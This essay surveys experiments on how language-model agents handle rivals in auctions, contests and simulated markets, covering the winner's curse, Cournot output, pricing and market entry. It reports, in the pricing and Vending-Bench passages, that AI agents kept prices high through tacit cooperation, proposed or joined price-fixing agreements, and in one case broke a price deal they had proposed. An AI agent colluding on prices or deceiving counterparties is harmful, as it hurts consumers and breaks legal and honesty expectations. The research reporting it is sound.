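Most auction experiments with language models put every agent into the auction and measure how much it bids. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about entry decisions, although a bidder can in effect stay out by bidding too little to win.

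### Why winning is bad news

In a common-value auction, the prize is worth the same to every bidder, but each bidder has only its own estimate of that value. The usual example is drilling rights for an oil field. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) uses takeovers in which two bidders compete for the same company. In the first-price version, each bidder submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid.

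Suppose the prize is worth V and each of n estimates is equally likely to fall anywhere from V − ε to V + ε. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one isn't. The n estimates divide a range of width 2ε into n + 1 gaps of equal average size, and the highest estimate lies one gap below the top. On average, it therefore exceeds the true value by

ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

If estimates can be wrong by up to ε, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.6ε with four bidders and 0.75ε with seven. For example, if an oil field is worth $100 million and estimates can be wrong by up to $10 million, the most optimistic of four companies will value it at $106 million on average, and the most optimistic of seven at $107.5 million. If all the companies bid their estimates, the winner overpays by $6 million or $7.5 million on average. This loss is called the winner's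 curse, and a bidder suffers it by forgetting that winning suggests its estimate was the highest and so probably too high.

Correct bids are much lower. If bidders know nothing else about V, there is an equilibrium in which each bids its estimate minus ε, the least the prize could be worth given that estimate. The winner then never loses money and earns 2ε/(n + 1) on average. For the oil field, that is $4 million with four bidders and $2.5 million with seven.

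The same selection can happen without an auction. Suppose twelve firms independently estimate what a new market is worth, and the six most optimistic enter. Those six will overestimate it by 0.46ε on average, even if none of the twelve firms is biased. Reference-group neglect is a similar mistake. An agent that makes it overlooks that rivals who choose to enter tend to be more skilled, much as a victim of the winner's curse overlooks that its own estimate is probably too high if it won.

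### Cursed equilibrium

The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin formalized this mistake in 2005 in a model they called cursed equilibrium. A cursed bidder knows how high its rivals tend to bid but underestimates how much those bids depend on the rivals' information. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the error, and the bidder acts as if there were a probability χ that its rivals' bids had nothing to do with their information.

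In the auction above, a bidder with estimate x that wins only when it has the highest estimate will value the prize it wins at

x − (1 − χ)ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

Suppose one of seven oil companies has an estimate of $107.5 million. It subtracts the full $7.5 million if χ is 0, half of that if χ is 0.5, and nothing if χ is 1. Telling a fully cursed bidder (χ = 1) about additional rivals would not make it more cautious about the prize, because the term containing n has disappeared.

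*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an experiment by Avery and Kagel. Two bidders each see a different number, drawn at random between 1 and 4, and the prize is worth the sum of the two numbers. In this second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A naive bidder who sees x assumes that the other number is 2.5, its average, and bids x + 2.5.

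If both bid this way, the winner pays y + 2.5 for a prize worth x + y, where y is the loser's number. The winner's profit is therefore x − 2.5, whatever y is. A bidder who sees 1.5 loses 1 whenever it wins, so it would do better to stay out. It failed to consider that its bid of 4 can win only when the other number is below 1.5. Winners still earn 0.5 on average, because the winning number averages 3, but in equilibrium they would earn twice as much. According to *Cursed Rationalizability*, naive bidding is more common among inexperienced bidders.

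### GPT-4o and the winner's curse

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, ran more than 1,000 auctions with language models as bidders. A later version of the study covers seven auction formats and five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the reasoning model GPT-5-mini and the small model Llama-3-8B. Each bidder read the rules and its own value or estimate, wrote a short plan and submitted a bid. The instructions were to maximise profit.

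For GPT-4o, the researchers also varied the number of bidders in common-value auctions.

| Bidders | First-price: winner's average profit | First-price: winners who made money | Second-price: winner's average profit | Second-price: winners who made money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 | 12% |

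The losses are good evidence of a mistake, since a bidder can always avoid losing money on average by bidding very low. But the downward trend doesn't show that GPT-4o reasoned worse when it had more rivals. If all bidders subtract a fixed amount from their estimates, the winner's profit in a first-price auction falls by 0.15ε when the number of bidders rises from four to seven, whether that amount is correct or far too small. Equilibrium profit falls by just as much.

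The model's better results in second-price auctions also do not show that it reasoned better there. Even bidders who bid their estimates would lose only a third as much as in a first-price auction, because the second-highest of four estimates exceeds the true value by only 0.2ε on average.

The second-price results do help to rule out the possibility that some of GPT-4o's losses might come from a general tendency to overbid. GPT-4o also bid too high in first-price auctions in which it knew exactly what the prize was worth to it, but in second-price auctions of that kind, when it made a mistake it usually bid too low. It still lost money in second-price common-value auctions with six or seven bidders, which suggests that it failed to account for what winning implied about the prize's value.

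Collusion probably doesn't explain why losses were smaller with few bidders. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* found collusion in small groups of models that met repeatedly, but in most of Shah and colleagues' auctions, the bidders met only once.

Shah and colleagues compare these results with a 1986 experiment by Kagel and Levin, reporting that human winners lost an average of about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. GPT-4o lost more in both cases, but the amounts are comparable only if the estimates were equally noisy in both studies. The human figures are also a little uncertain. In the first version of their study, Shah and colleagues wrote that the curse "barely bites" with three or four bidders in the 1986 experiment, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of $1.68.

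These losses also affect whether an agent should enter. With seven bidders, each wins one auction in seven on average, so a bidder loses an average of about 79 cents per auction entered. With four bidders, the average loss is about 64 cents. An agent that bids this way should stay out, even if a better bidder could make money in the same auction. To decide whether to enter, an agent therefore needs to anticipate its own mistakes as well as its rivals' behaviour.

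Shah and colleagues told the models how many bidders there were, but real bidders often don't know. Lauermann and Speit (2023), in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, show that low bids can bring a "winner's blessing" when the number is unknown. A low bid is most likely to win when there are few rivals, and beating a few rivals is weaker evidence that the bidder overestimated the item's value than beating many. A sensible bidder must therefore infer from a win both how many others bid and what they knew.

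### When rivals' estimates don't matter

In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the prize is worth to it, and that value doesn't depend on anybody else's information. Winning therefore doesn't suggest that the bidder overestimated the prize. Rivals still matter in a first-price auction, because how far below its value a bidder should bid depends on how many rivals it has. If values are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, the equilibrium bid with n bidders is (n − 1)/n of the bidder's value, which is two-thirds with three bidders and nine-tenths with ten.

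More rivals therefore call for *higher* bids. A bidder who applies this rule in a common-value auction will bid more aggressively as the number of rivals grows, even though winning against more rivals is a stronger sign of having overestimated the item's value. In a second-price private-value auction, the best bid is the bidder's own value regardless of the number of rivals, so neglecting them does not lower the bidder's payoff.

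Shah and colleagues measured how far bids were from the theoretical benchmark, as a percentage of the benchmark's average. They reconstructed the figures for people from published summaries of earlier experiments.

| Bidders | First-price, private value | Second-price, private value | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
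| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | 54.1% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 53.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30.2% | 14.8% |

The common-value figures use a different benchmark, based on profits, so they can't be compared directly with the private-value ones. But the contrast for GPT-5-mini is too large to come only from the difference in benchmarks. It bid almost perfectly in private-value auctions, where it needed to know only how many rivals it had and how they would bid. It made substantial errors in common-value auctions, where it also needed to infer what beating those rivals implied about the item's value.

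One possible reason is that the private-value solutions are in every auction textbook. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* argues that language models solve well-known games by retrieving answers from their training text instead of working them out. The common-value solution is less familiar and depends more on the details of the auction. GPT-5-mini's errors may also differ from GPT-4o's. The reported results can't rule this out, because the percentages measure the size of an error but not its direction, and Shah and colleagues report winners' losses by number of bidders only for GPT-4o.

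Another set of auctions suggests that GPT-4o has trouble imagining situations that haven't happened yet. In a clock auction, the price rises step by step until only one bidder is left. GPT-4o's average error was 10.7% with a sealed bid, but 0.8% in a clock auction with the same best strategy. The error was 0.5% when the researchers hid the other bidders' departures, so seeing what rivals did evidently wasn't what helped. In the clock auction, GPT-4o made one simple decision at a time, whereas a sealed bid requires thinking through every price in advance. Avoiding the winner's curse takes similar reasoning, since a bidder has to imagine that it has won and ask why.

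The models do take some account of rivals. In a simulated eBay auction with a fixed closing time, the winner placed its final bid in the last period, when rivals had no time to respond, in 19 of 30 auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late bid, winners did this in only 2 of 30. The instructions mentioned eBay, so the models may have imitated what they had read about bidding there, but they changed their timing when the rule changed.

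### Other studies and newer models

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, also found the winner's curse. ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid below their estimates, but not by enough when those estimates were high. When estimates were low, the models made little allowance for the chance that the true value was higher. The study is framed as research on competition between humans and AI, but its "human" bidders were programs, some of which followed equilibrium strategies, so the results don't show how people and models differ.

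Feedback about past results made the curse less severe in these auctions, but GPT-4o did not improve over fifteen rounds of private-value auctions in the study by Shah and colleagues. Perhaps losing money is a clearer signal than earning slightly less than possible. However, a bidder can learn from losses to bid less without understanding why it lost, and might then bid wrongly again when the number of rivals changes.

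*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* also found that equilibrium bidding may no longer be the best response when models bid aggressively, so a bidder who knows the equilibrium strategy can't assume that the others will follow it.

Most evidence on newer models comes from auctions without a winner's curse. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that they bid close to truthfully in second-price private-value auctions. No published common-value experiment appears to have used the leading models of late 2026.

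A correct forecast of rivals' bids doesn't guarantee a good bid. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave small reasoning models estimates of how rivals would bid in a pay-your-bid auction, which a calculator could turn into the best bid. The models lost most of the value after they had written down what the best option was worth. Part of that loss may come from the experiment, which sometimes forced a model to answer before it had finished. But the models' behavior resembles that of people in Cain and colleagues' experiments who made reasonable forecasts of their rivals and then chose as if they had not made them.

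### Contests in which everyone pays

Losers in an ordinary auction pay nothing, but in many competitions, including grant applications, lobbying and races to develop a product, losers don't recover what they spent. Economists use two main models of such contests, which differ in how spending affects the chance of winning.

In a Tullock contest, spending more improves a player's chance without guaranteeing a win. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), which is about steering contestants towards suitable contests, gives the general form. In the simplest version, a player who spends e while all the others together spend E wins a prize worth V with probability e/(e + E). The player's expected profit is

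Ve/(e + E) − e

An extra dollar stops being worthwhile when VE/(e + E)² equals 1. If all n players are equal, E is (n − 1)e, and the equilibrium spending per player is

e = V(n − 1)/n²

Together the players spend V(n − 1)/n, and each expects a profit of V/n². The table applies these formulas to a prize of $100.

| Players | Each spends | Total spending | Each player's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
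| 2 | $25.00 | $50.00 | $25.00 |
| 4 | $18.75 | $75.00 | $6.25 |
| 7 | $12.24 | $85.71 | $2.04 |
| 12 | $7.64 | $91.67 | $0.69 |

When players all choose their effort at once, it takes many of them for their combined effort to be worth nearly as much as the prize. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that a small number is enough when they choose one after another.

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins and everybody pays their own bid. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) calls this a perfectly discriminating contest. If everyone values the prize at V, no predictable bid can be an equilibrium, because a rival could beat it by a cent. In the symmetric equilibrium, players choose at random, and the probability of bidding less than b is

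(b/V)^(1/(n − 1))

In equilibrium, the average bid is V/n, so the players together spend the whole prize on average and nobody expects a profit. A player in a crowded all-pay auction effectively stays out most of the time by bidding very little, and occasionally bids a lot. With twelve players and a $100 prize, for example, each bids less than $1 about two-thirds of the time.

This strategy is hard for a language model to follow. In Foster's experiments, models tended to pick the more likely option every time instead of randomising. If copies of one model settle on the same bid, they will all pay it but only one will win.

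### Entering too often and spending too much

Competition neglect can affect both whether players take part and how much they spend. Suppose twelve players can each pay $5 to enter a Tullock contest with a $100 prize. Four entrants would each make $6.25 before the fee and $1.25 after it. Five entrants would each lose $1 after the fee, so the contest has a capacity of four.

If every player expects exactly three rivals, all twelve enter. Their losses then depend on whether they learn the true number of entrants before they spend.

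| What the twelve entrants believe when they spend | Each spends | Each player's average result, after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| There are twelve entrants | $7.64 | −$4.31 |
| There are four entrants | $18.75 | −$15.42 |
| There are no other entrants | 1 cent | +$3.32 |

Excess entry costs each player $4.31, and spending as if there were only three rivals costs another $11.11. An experiment that records only total losses would not separate the two.

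The last row shows why the amount spent is, by itself, a poor measure of neglect. A player who completely forgets about rivals sees no need to spend more than a cent. If all twelve players make this mistake, the contest is badly overcrowded, but they spend so little that they do better than four well-informed entrants would. Spending is highest when players expect one rival and falls as they expect more, so partial neglect leads to overspending in a large contest.

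The same is true of all-pay auctions. If twelve players each expect only one rival, they will bid $50 on average, or $600 in total for a $100 prize. Players who expect no rivals will bid close to nothing.

In a Tullock contest with n equal players, a prize V and no entry fee, each player expects a profit of V/n² if all spend the equilibrium amount. This profit shrinks as more players enter but stays positive, so none would earn more by staying out. An experiment on excess entry therefore needs either an entry fee or a safe payment for those who decline.

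### Models in contests

There still appears to be no published comparison of models and people in Tullock contests. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* found none for all-pay auctions either, but it overlooks the first version of the study by Shah and colleagues. That version ran all-pay auctions with GPT-4 models and compared the results in general terms with those of human experiments.

Three bidders, each with a private value between $0 and $99, competed over fifteen rounds. In equilibrium, a bidder with value v should bid

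2v³/(3 × 99²)

or $8.50 for a value of $50 and $66 for a value of $99. The average is $16.50, half the average equilibrium bid in a first-price auction with the same values. The models' bids were generally lowest in the all-pay auction, but a statistical test did not detect a difference between these bids and their first-price bids (p = 0.26).

The models may therefore have barely adjusted to the rule that losers pay too. Their first-price bids were already above equilibrium, so similar bids in an all-pay auction would mean heavy overspending. People also tend to overspend in all-pay auctions, though in some experiments those who value the prize least spend too little, as if they had decided not to compete. The evidence about the models is only suggestive, because the same agents bid in every round and their bids weren't independent. Every agent also had to submit a bid, though it could be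 zero.

Affonso's 25 models also played all-pay auctions, but the paper combines the auction results with those from other competitive games in a single index. All the models scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on this index, with no consistent difference between developers. If models from different companies compete in similar ways, mixing them may not remove a shared tendency to overspend. But averaging several games could hide large differences between models in one of them, and each of the nine most advanced models played only one trial against each fixed opponent in each game.

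*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) studied the war of attrition, in which players keep paying until all but one give up. Even after further training, agents without a step for reflecting on earlier play did about as well as the original model.

The best direct comparison with people comes from Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed budget among several contests. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) had more than 200 people and a number of language models act as presidential candidates, who each divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate with more trips to a state won it, and the candidate with more states won the match. They matched every strategy against every other one.

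People took all of the top ten places, both when there were few model strategies and when there were as many model strategies as human ones. The models tended to submit simple, stereotyped allocations. The best human strategies put most of their trips into a few states, and many assigned 21 trips to some of those states, enough to beat a rival who chose the round number 20.

Players in this game couldn't stay out, and they had no reason to hold back because unspent trips were worth nothing. The tournament therefore tested how well they anticipated their rivals' allocations, not whether they entered or spent too much. The human players weren't especially attentive to their rivals either. They hardly changed their strategies when language models joined, even though the best allocation depends on what the other players do.

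## Simulated markets run by language models

Simulated markets provide the strongest evidence against the idea that language models generally ignore their rivals. They usually last for dozens or hundreds of rounds with the same competitors throughout, whereas bidders in most auction experiments with language models meet only once and learn little about one another. But almost none of these markets lets firms decide whether to enter, so the evidence mostly concerns how much firms produce or charge once they are in.

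### What ignoring a rival would look like

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the market price falls as their total output rises. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, use a simple version in which two firms produce x and y units, and every unit earns 15 minus the total output. The first firm's profit is

x(15 − x − y)

and its best output is (15 − y)/2. A firm that ignored its rival would act as if y were zero and produce 7.5.

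| What both firms do | Output of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rival completely | 7.5 | 0 |
| Expect the rival to produce 4 | 5.5 | 22 |
| Play the equilibrium | 5 | 25 |
| Maximise their combined profit | 3.75 | 28.1 |

Neglecting rivals leads to too much output in a Cournot market, just as it leads to too much entry in the market-entry game, but small errors matter less in the Cournot market. A Cournot firm that underestimates its rival's output by one unit produces only half a unit too much. In the twelve-player entry game, when players underestimated the number of rival entrants by one, all twelve entered. Agents could therefore do well in a Cournot market while still neglecting their rivals enough to overcrowd an entry game.

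Neglecting a rival can even raise a firm's profit if the rival doesn't do the same. If one firm ignores its rival and produces 7.5, the other's best response is to cut back to 3.75. The first firm then earns 28.1 and the second earns 14.1. Total output is therefore a better sign of neglect than any one firm's profit.

### Firms that produced too little

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) found the opposite of what competitor neglect would predict. In each round, GPT-4 chose a firm's output and how much to invest in lowering its costs. It received its own past decisions and profits and the market's price and total output, but not the formula relating price to total output.

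When two GPT-4 firms competed for 300 rounds, they produced less than the equilibrium amount, sometimes only about half. Across nine runs, average prices ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the equilibrium price. GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in all three runs against a program that always produced the equilibrium amount, and in all three against a program that always chose the best response to the previous round. Its low output against a copy of itself therefore depended at least partly on the opponent.

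Deshpande and Jacobson also ran three markets with five GPT-4 firms of different sizes. Prices were 12% to 32% above equilibrium. The four larger firms produced less than their equilibrium output, while the smallest produced more. Producing more is the best response when rivals hold back, so the small firm's extra output does not necessarily mean it neglected them. When best-responding programs replaced the two largest firms, the smallest firm no longer produced far above its equilibrium level, a change that a firm ignoring its rivals would have had no reason to make.

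Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the firms deliberately held back output to keep prices high. They point out that GPT-4 invested close to the best amount, and that firms playing best responses would have reached the equilibrium within a few rounds. Neither point is strong evidence of intent. The best investment was almost always the maximum allowed, which is easy to find without considering rivals. And the fact that best responses would have led to the equilibrium doesn't show that GPT-4 could have played them and chose not to. Output may have stayed low partly because the firms were slow to try higher levels. Whatever the reason, they didn't flood the market as firms that ignored their rivals would have done. But the instructions asked them to work out their opponents' strategies, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done so unprompted.

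Yao and colleagues observed two agents running on Gemini Pro begin to cooperate over several rounds. Both started at the equilibrium output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed in the third, and by the fifth both were producing 3.75, the best amount for the pair. When the researchers made one agent's rival increase its output to 5.625, the agent retaliated by producing 5, then returned to 3.75 after the rival cut back. Cooperation also faded as the last round approached and little future profit remained to protect. An agent that ignored its rival would not have changed its output in these ways.

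Cooperation depended heavily on the agents' goals and what they knew. The agents cooperated when Yao and colleagues gave them a long-run goal and told them that one firm's gain need not be another's loss. Agents meant to maximise only their immediate profit converged on the equilibrium instead. In larger groups, agents cooperated when they could see what each rival did, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. A Cournot firm needs only the total to calculate its best output, so these agents seem to have relied on comparing themselves with particular rivals.

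The same study included a resource-sharing game in which each agent bid for part of a network's capacity, received a share in proportion to its bid, and paid the bid. With the payoffs Yao and colleagues used, this game is a Tullock contest. Two agents competing for a resource worth 2 should each bid 0.5 in equilibrium and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half of the resource but earns 0.9. The agents learned to make low bids, which is the opposite of the overspending that partial neglect would cause in a large contest. But their prompt included an explanation that everyone would gain from lower bids, a recommendation to signal with a low bid, and a suggestion to punish a rival that took advantage. The experiment shows that the agents could restrain their bids, but it provides little evidence about whether they would have thought to do so without the prompt's advice.

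### High prices are harder to interpret

In other simulated markets, firms choose prices instead of quantities. A high price in these markets can mean that firms are restraining themselves or that they are ignoring one another, since a firm that ignores its rivals will charge the same price as if it were the only seller.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four firms selling similar products. Each firm used the cheapest model from one of four developers, with reasoning kept to a minimum, and saw all four firms' prices from the previous 20 rounds. In equilibrium, every firm charges 1.33. Their combined profit is highest when they all charge 2.05. The table shows the results when all four firms used the same model. Profits are scaled so that 0% is the equilibrium profit and 100% is the highest combined profit.

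| Model | First price | Average price in the last 50 rounds | Profit on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | always 2.50 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | always 3.00 | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 on average | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 on average | 2.62 | −15% |

Prices and profits alone can't show that these firms were taking their rivals into account, even though Claude and Gemini seem to have cooperated successfully and GPT-5 nano does not. GPT-5 nano's profits were low because its prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Lee's demand formula implies that a firm with no rivals would charge about 1.80. If all four firms ignored the others and charged that price, they would score about 82%, slightly more than the Claude firms did.

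The firms' reactions to price cuts are better evidence of whether they paid attention to rivals. When a rival newly undercut them during the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini firms lowered their own price in the next round about half the time. Later they did so only about a fifth of the time. Roughly half of both models' notes to themselves included words such as "cooperate" and "coordinate". The firms evidently paid attention to rivals while prices were settling and then mostly stopped reacting. In mixed markets, their weaker reaction let DeepSeek firms charge a few cents less and take a larger share of the profit.

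Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, show how much the outcome depends on the information firms give their agents. In their main market, two firms sell identical goods, and the cheaper firm gets all the customers. Each can gain by slightly undercutting the other, so the equilibrium price is close to cost.

Agents that set a new price every round and saw a full record of both firms' prices kept prices high, leaving consumers only 15% of the total gains from trade. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds competed prices down until consumers received 95%. This second group also chose probabilities for a range of prices instead of a single price, but further tests in a market with differentiated goods suggested that this difference mattered less than the information agents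 saw. Hiding rivals' prices and summarising the history each cut the price increase roughly in half.

The agents' notes changed in the same direction. When agents had detailed histories and could see rivals' prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival. When they had summaries and couldn't see rivals' prices, 3% to 6% did. The notes may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but they suggest that an agent's attention to rivals depends partly on whether its instructions and data include information about them.

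Agents could still do well without seeing what their rivals charged. In 2,000-round contests against four standard learning algorithms, the agents that worked from summaries earned 71% to 72% of the two firms' combined profit by finding prices that sold well and lowering their prices faster than the algorithms did. Trial and error can replace reasoning about competitors if an agent gets enough rounds and each mistake loses little money, but a company deciding whether to build a factory gets few tries, and its mistakes are expensive.

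Bichler and colleagues also tried markets with three and four firms. Adding firms did not always lower prices, and four agents with full price histories all ended up charging the highest possible price. But they ran each of these larger markets only once, so the results may not be typical.

### Vending machines at one location

Some of the clearest examples of agents thinking about their rivals come from Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to one another.

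Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports how three models performed in four Arena games and when playing alone.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. All three models made less money in the Arena than alone, but businesses that share customers should expect to earn less even if they anticipate their rivals perfectly, so the drop isn't evidence that the models neglected their competitors.

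The models' behaviour towards one another is more informative because it shows that they had noticed their profits depended on what their rivals charged. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part.

Agents also broke such agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Breaking the agreement may have been dishonest, but it was not a sign of competition neglect, because undercutting rivals is more profitable when an agreement keeps their prices high.

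These agents had a few named competitors, who sometimes emailed them, so rivals were hard to overlook. Andon Labs also chose the location, so the agents never had to decide whether a street with two vending machines was a good place for a third.

### An asset with a known value

People often create price bubbles in experimental asset markets, even when they have enough information to work out what the asset is worth. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would do the same. In each market, 20 copies of one model could hold cash or buy shares over 30 rounds. A share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 each round, with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. At the end, every share was worth 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, the same return as cash, so 14 was also the right price throughout.

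The models did not produce the large bubbles seen in human markets. Henning and colleagues report squared errors, whose square roots show how far prices typically were from 14. This distance was about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models. It was about 21 for the average price across 19 human markets. Grok-2, GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large showed smaller bubbles, as did one of three markets that mixed all six models. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

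However, a trader can avoid a bubble without paying much attention to rivals. If it calculates that a share is worth 14, buys below that price and sells above it, it will do well without thinking about anyone else. Some human bubbles may even arise because traders think about others too much, buying an overpriced share in the hope of reselling it for more. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models didn't join in speculative buying, but only weak evidence that they considered their competitors.

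The traders also forecast prices, which depend on what other traders do. GPT-4o's forecasts for the current round were too low by 0.04 on average, compared with 1.54 for people. But a forecast near 14 is easy to get right when every trader is a copy of the same model making the same calculation. Many real investments have no such agreed value, and copies trading them could all act on the same wrong estimate.

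### Fifty shippers and a favourite carrier

The main evidence on the other side comes from *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), which simulated a freight market where 50 companies each had one load to send every day for 30 days. Language model agents chose among 20 trucking companies based on their prices, customer ratings, sizes and specialities. Each agent ranked three trucking companies, and the load went to the highest-ranked one that wasn't full.

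On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents put the same carrier first, depending on the run. Carriers could handle only 27 to 70 tons a day and the average load was 16 tons, so that carrier had room for perhaps two to four loads. Agents using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly preferred the same carrier in the same market. The preferred carrier was typically a sensible choice for a company acting alone, such as a cheap carrier with good ratings.

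In the default market, which used GPT-5.4 mini, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on the first day. That share fell during the first week and settled at 42%, compared with 18% when agents chose at random. The capacity limit caused most of the decline, because agents whose loads failed or went to other carriers had to try alternatives. Rising prices at the popular carriers sped up the decline, but they also raised the average price that shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96.

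Showing each carrier's remaining capacity prevented most of the crowding. It reduced the top three carriers' final share by 0.15 according to the paper's discussion, or 0.17 according to its detailed comparison. It also roughly doubled the shippers' average gain per load, from 0.19 to 0.41. Mixing models from the three developers had no clear effect, probably because the models shared a favourite carrier.

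The capacity display worked partly because agents no longer had to predict what their rivals would do. Ezaki and colleagues updated it during the day as the carriers filled up, so agents that chose later could see the effect of earlier choices. The agents used information about crowding when they had it, but this doesn't show that they could have anticipated the crowding themselves.

The first-day crowding also may not have been a mistake. The software handled loads in random order and checked each agent's list only when its turn came. An agent therefore lost almost nothing that day by listing a popular carrier first, because it could still get its second choice if that carrier had room. The greater risk was listing three popular carriers and finding them all full. Unserved loads are therefore better evidence of neglect than first choices are. Roughly a tenth of loads went unserved over the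 month in the default market, but almost none did when agents could see remaining capacity.

Even those failures may not reflect how the models would behave if they knew about their rivals. The agents were told that a carrier might be fully booked, but not how many other shippers there were or that those shippers used similar agents. All the agents also had the same instructions apart from a stated priority, such as cost or reliability, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day crowding as an upper bound on crowding among independently built systems.

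### Why the results differ

The firms in the Cournot, pricing and vending simulations faced the same one to four competitors throughout. They usually saw their rivals' prices or total output, and after each round they learned how well their own choices had worked. The shippers had 49 unseen competitors and made their first choice with no history to learn from.

The first round seems to matter more than the type of market. Before they had any history, Lee's pricing agents behaved just as uniformly as the shippers. All 220 Gemini firms across Lee's markets opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 Claude firms at 2.50. The Gemini firms usually corrected their first price, but in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets it stayed at 3.00, so far above the most profitable level that each firm earned less than half of its equilibrium profit.

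Firms can all profit when they all keep prices high, but shippers that all choose the same carrier get in each other's way. Ballestero and colleagues found, with cities and months, that copies of a model match one another more easily than they differ. This tendency helps copies keep prices high, but it could also make them overcrowd a market with limited room.

Feedback helps copies of a model spread out only if it gives them different reasons to act. In the server experiment, copies that received the same feedback crowded together again on the other server. The shippers probably spread out more successfully because they had different loads, priorities and records of past failures.

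### Markets without an entry decision

Like a shipper on the first day, an agent considering a new market may not know who else is considering it until it has already spent its money. None of these simulations tested how agents decide whether to enter a market. The researchers fixed the number of firms in the Cournot and pricing markets, and carriers could neither join nor leave the freight market. A Cournot firm could produce nothing and a trader could keep its cash, but neither had to weigh an entry cost against expected profits. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs lets agents choose their own businesses, but those businesses compete in the real economy, where nobody knows the capacity of each market.

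The two-firm Cournot example shows why an agent that cooperates well with the rivals it can see may still make a bad decision about entry. Suppose every firm must pay 20 to operate. Two cooperating firms each earn 28.1 before this cost and 8.1 after it, so the market looks attractive to a third. But if a third firm enters and all three play the three-firm equilibrium, each earns 14.1 before the cost and loses 5.9 after it. Even if all three cooperate perfectly, each earns 18.75 before the cost and loses 1.25 after it.

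## What happens as more competitors use the same model

No published experiment on market-entry games appears to have varied the share of competitors that run the same model. But we can calculate how a given correlation between competitors' actions would affect entry, and two studies from 2026 measured how strongly language models' choices correlate in similar settings.

### How correlation overcrowds a market

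Suppose 100 agents can enter a market with a capacity of 55, and each enters with probability 0.5. On average 50 enter, which is below both capacity and the 54.5 expected in the symmetric equilibrium. If the agents choose independently, the number of entrants has a standard deviation of 5, so it usually falls between 45 and 55. It exceeds capacity in about 14% of rounds.

If every pair of agents has an action correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of entrants (the square of the standard deviation) is

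Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of agents and p is the probability that each one enters. With a correlation of 0.22, the standard deviation rises from 5 to about 24, and more than 55 agents enter in about 41% of rounds. Average entry is still 50.

These percentages assume that the number of entrants follows a bell curve, but the true values depend on how the correlation arises. If a shared signal makes every agent more likely to enter in half the rounds and less likely in the other half, the market is overcrowded about 50% of the time at a correlation of 0.22.

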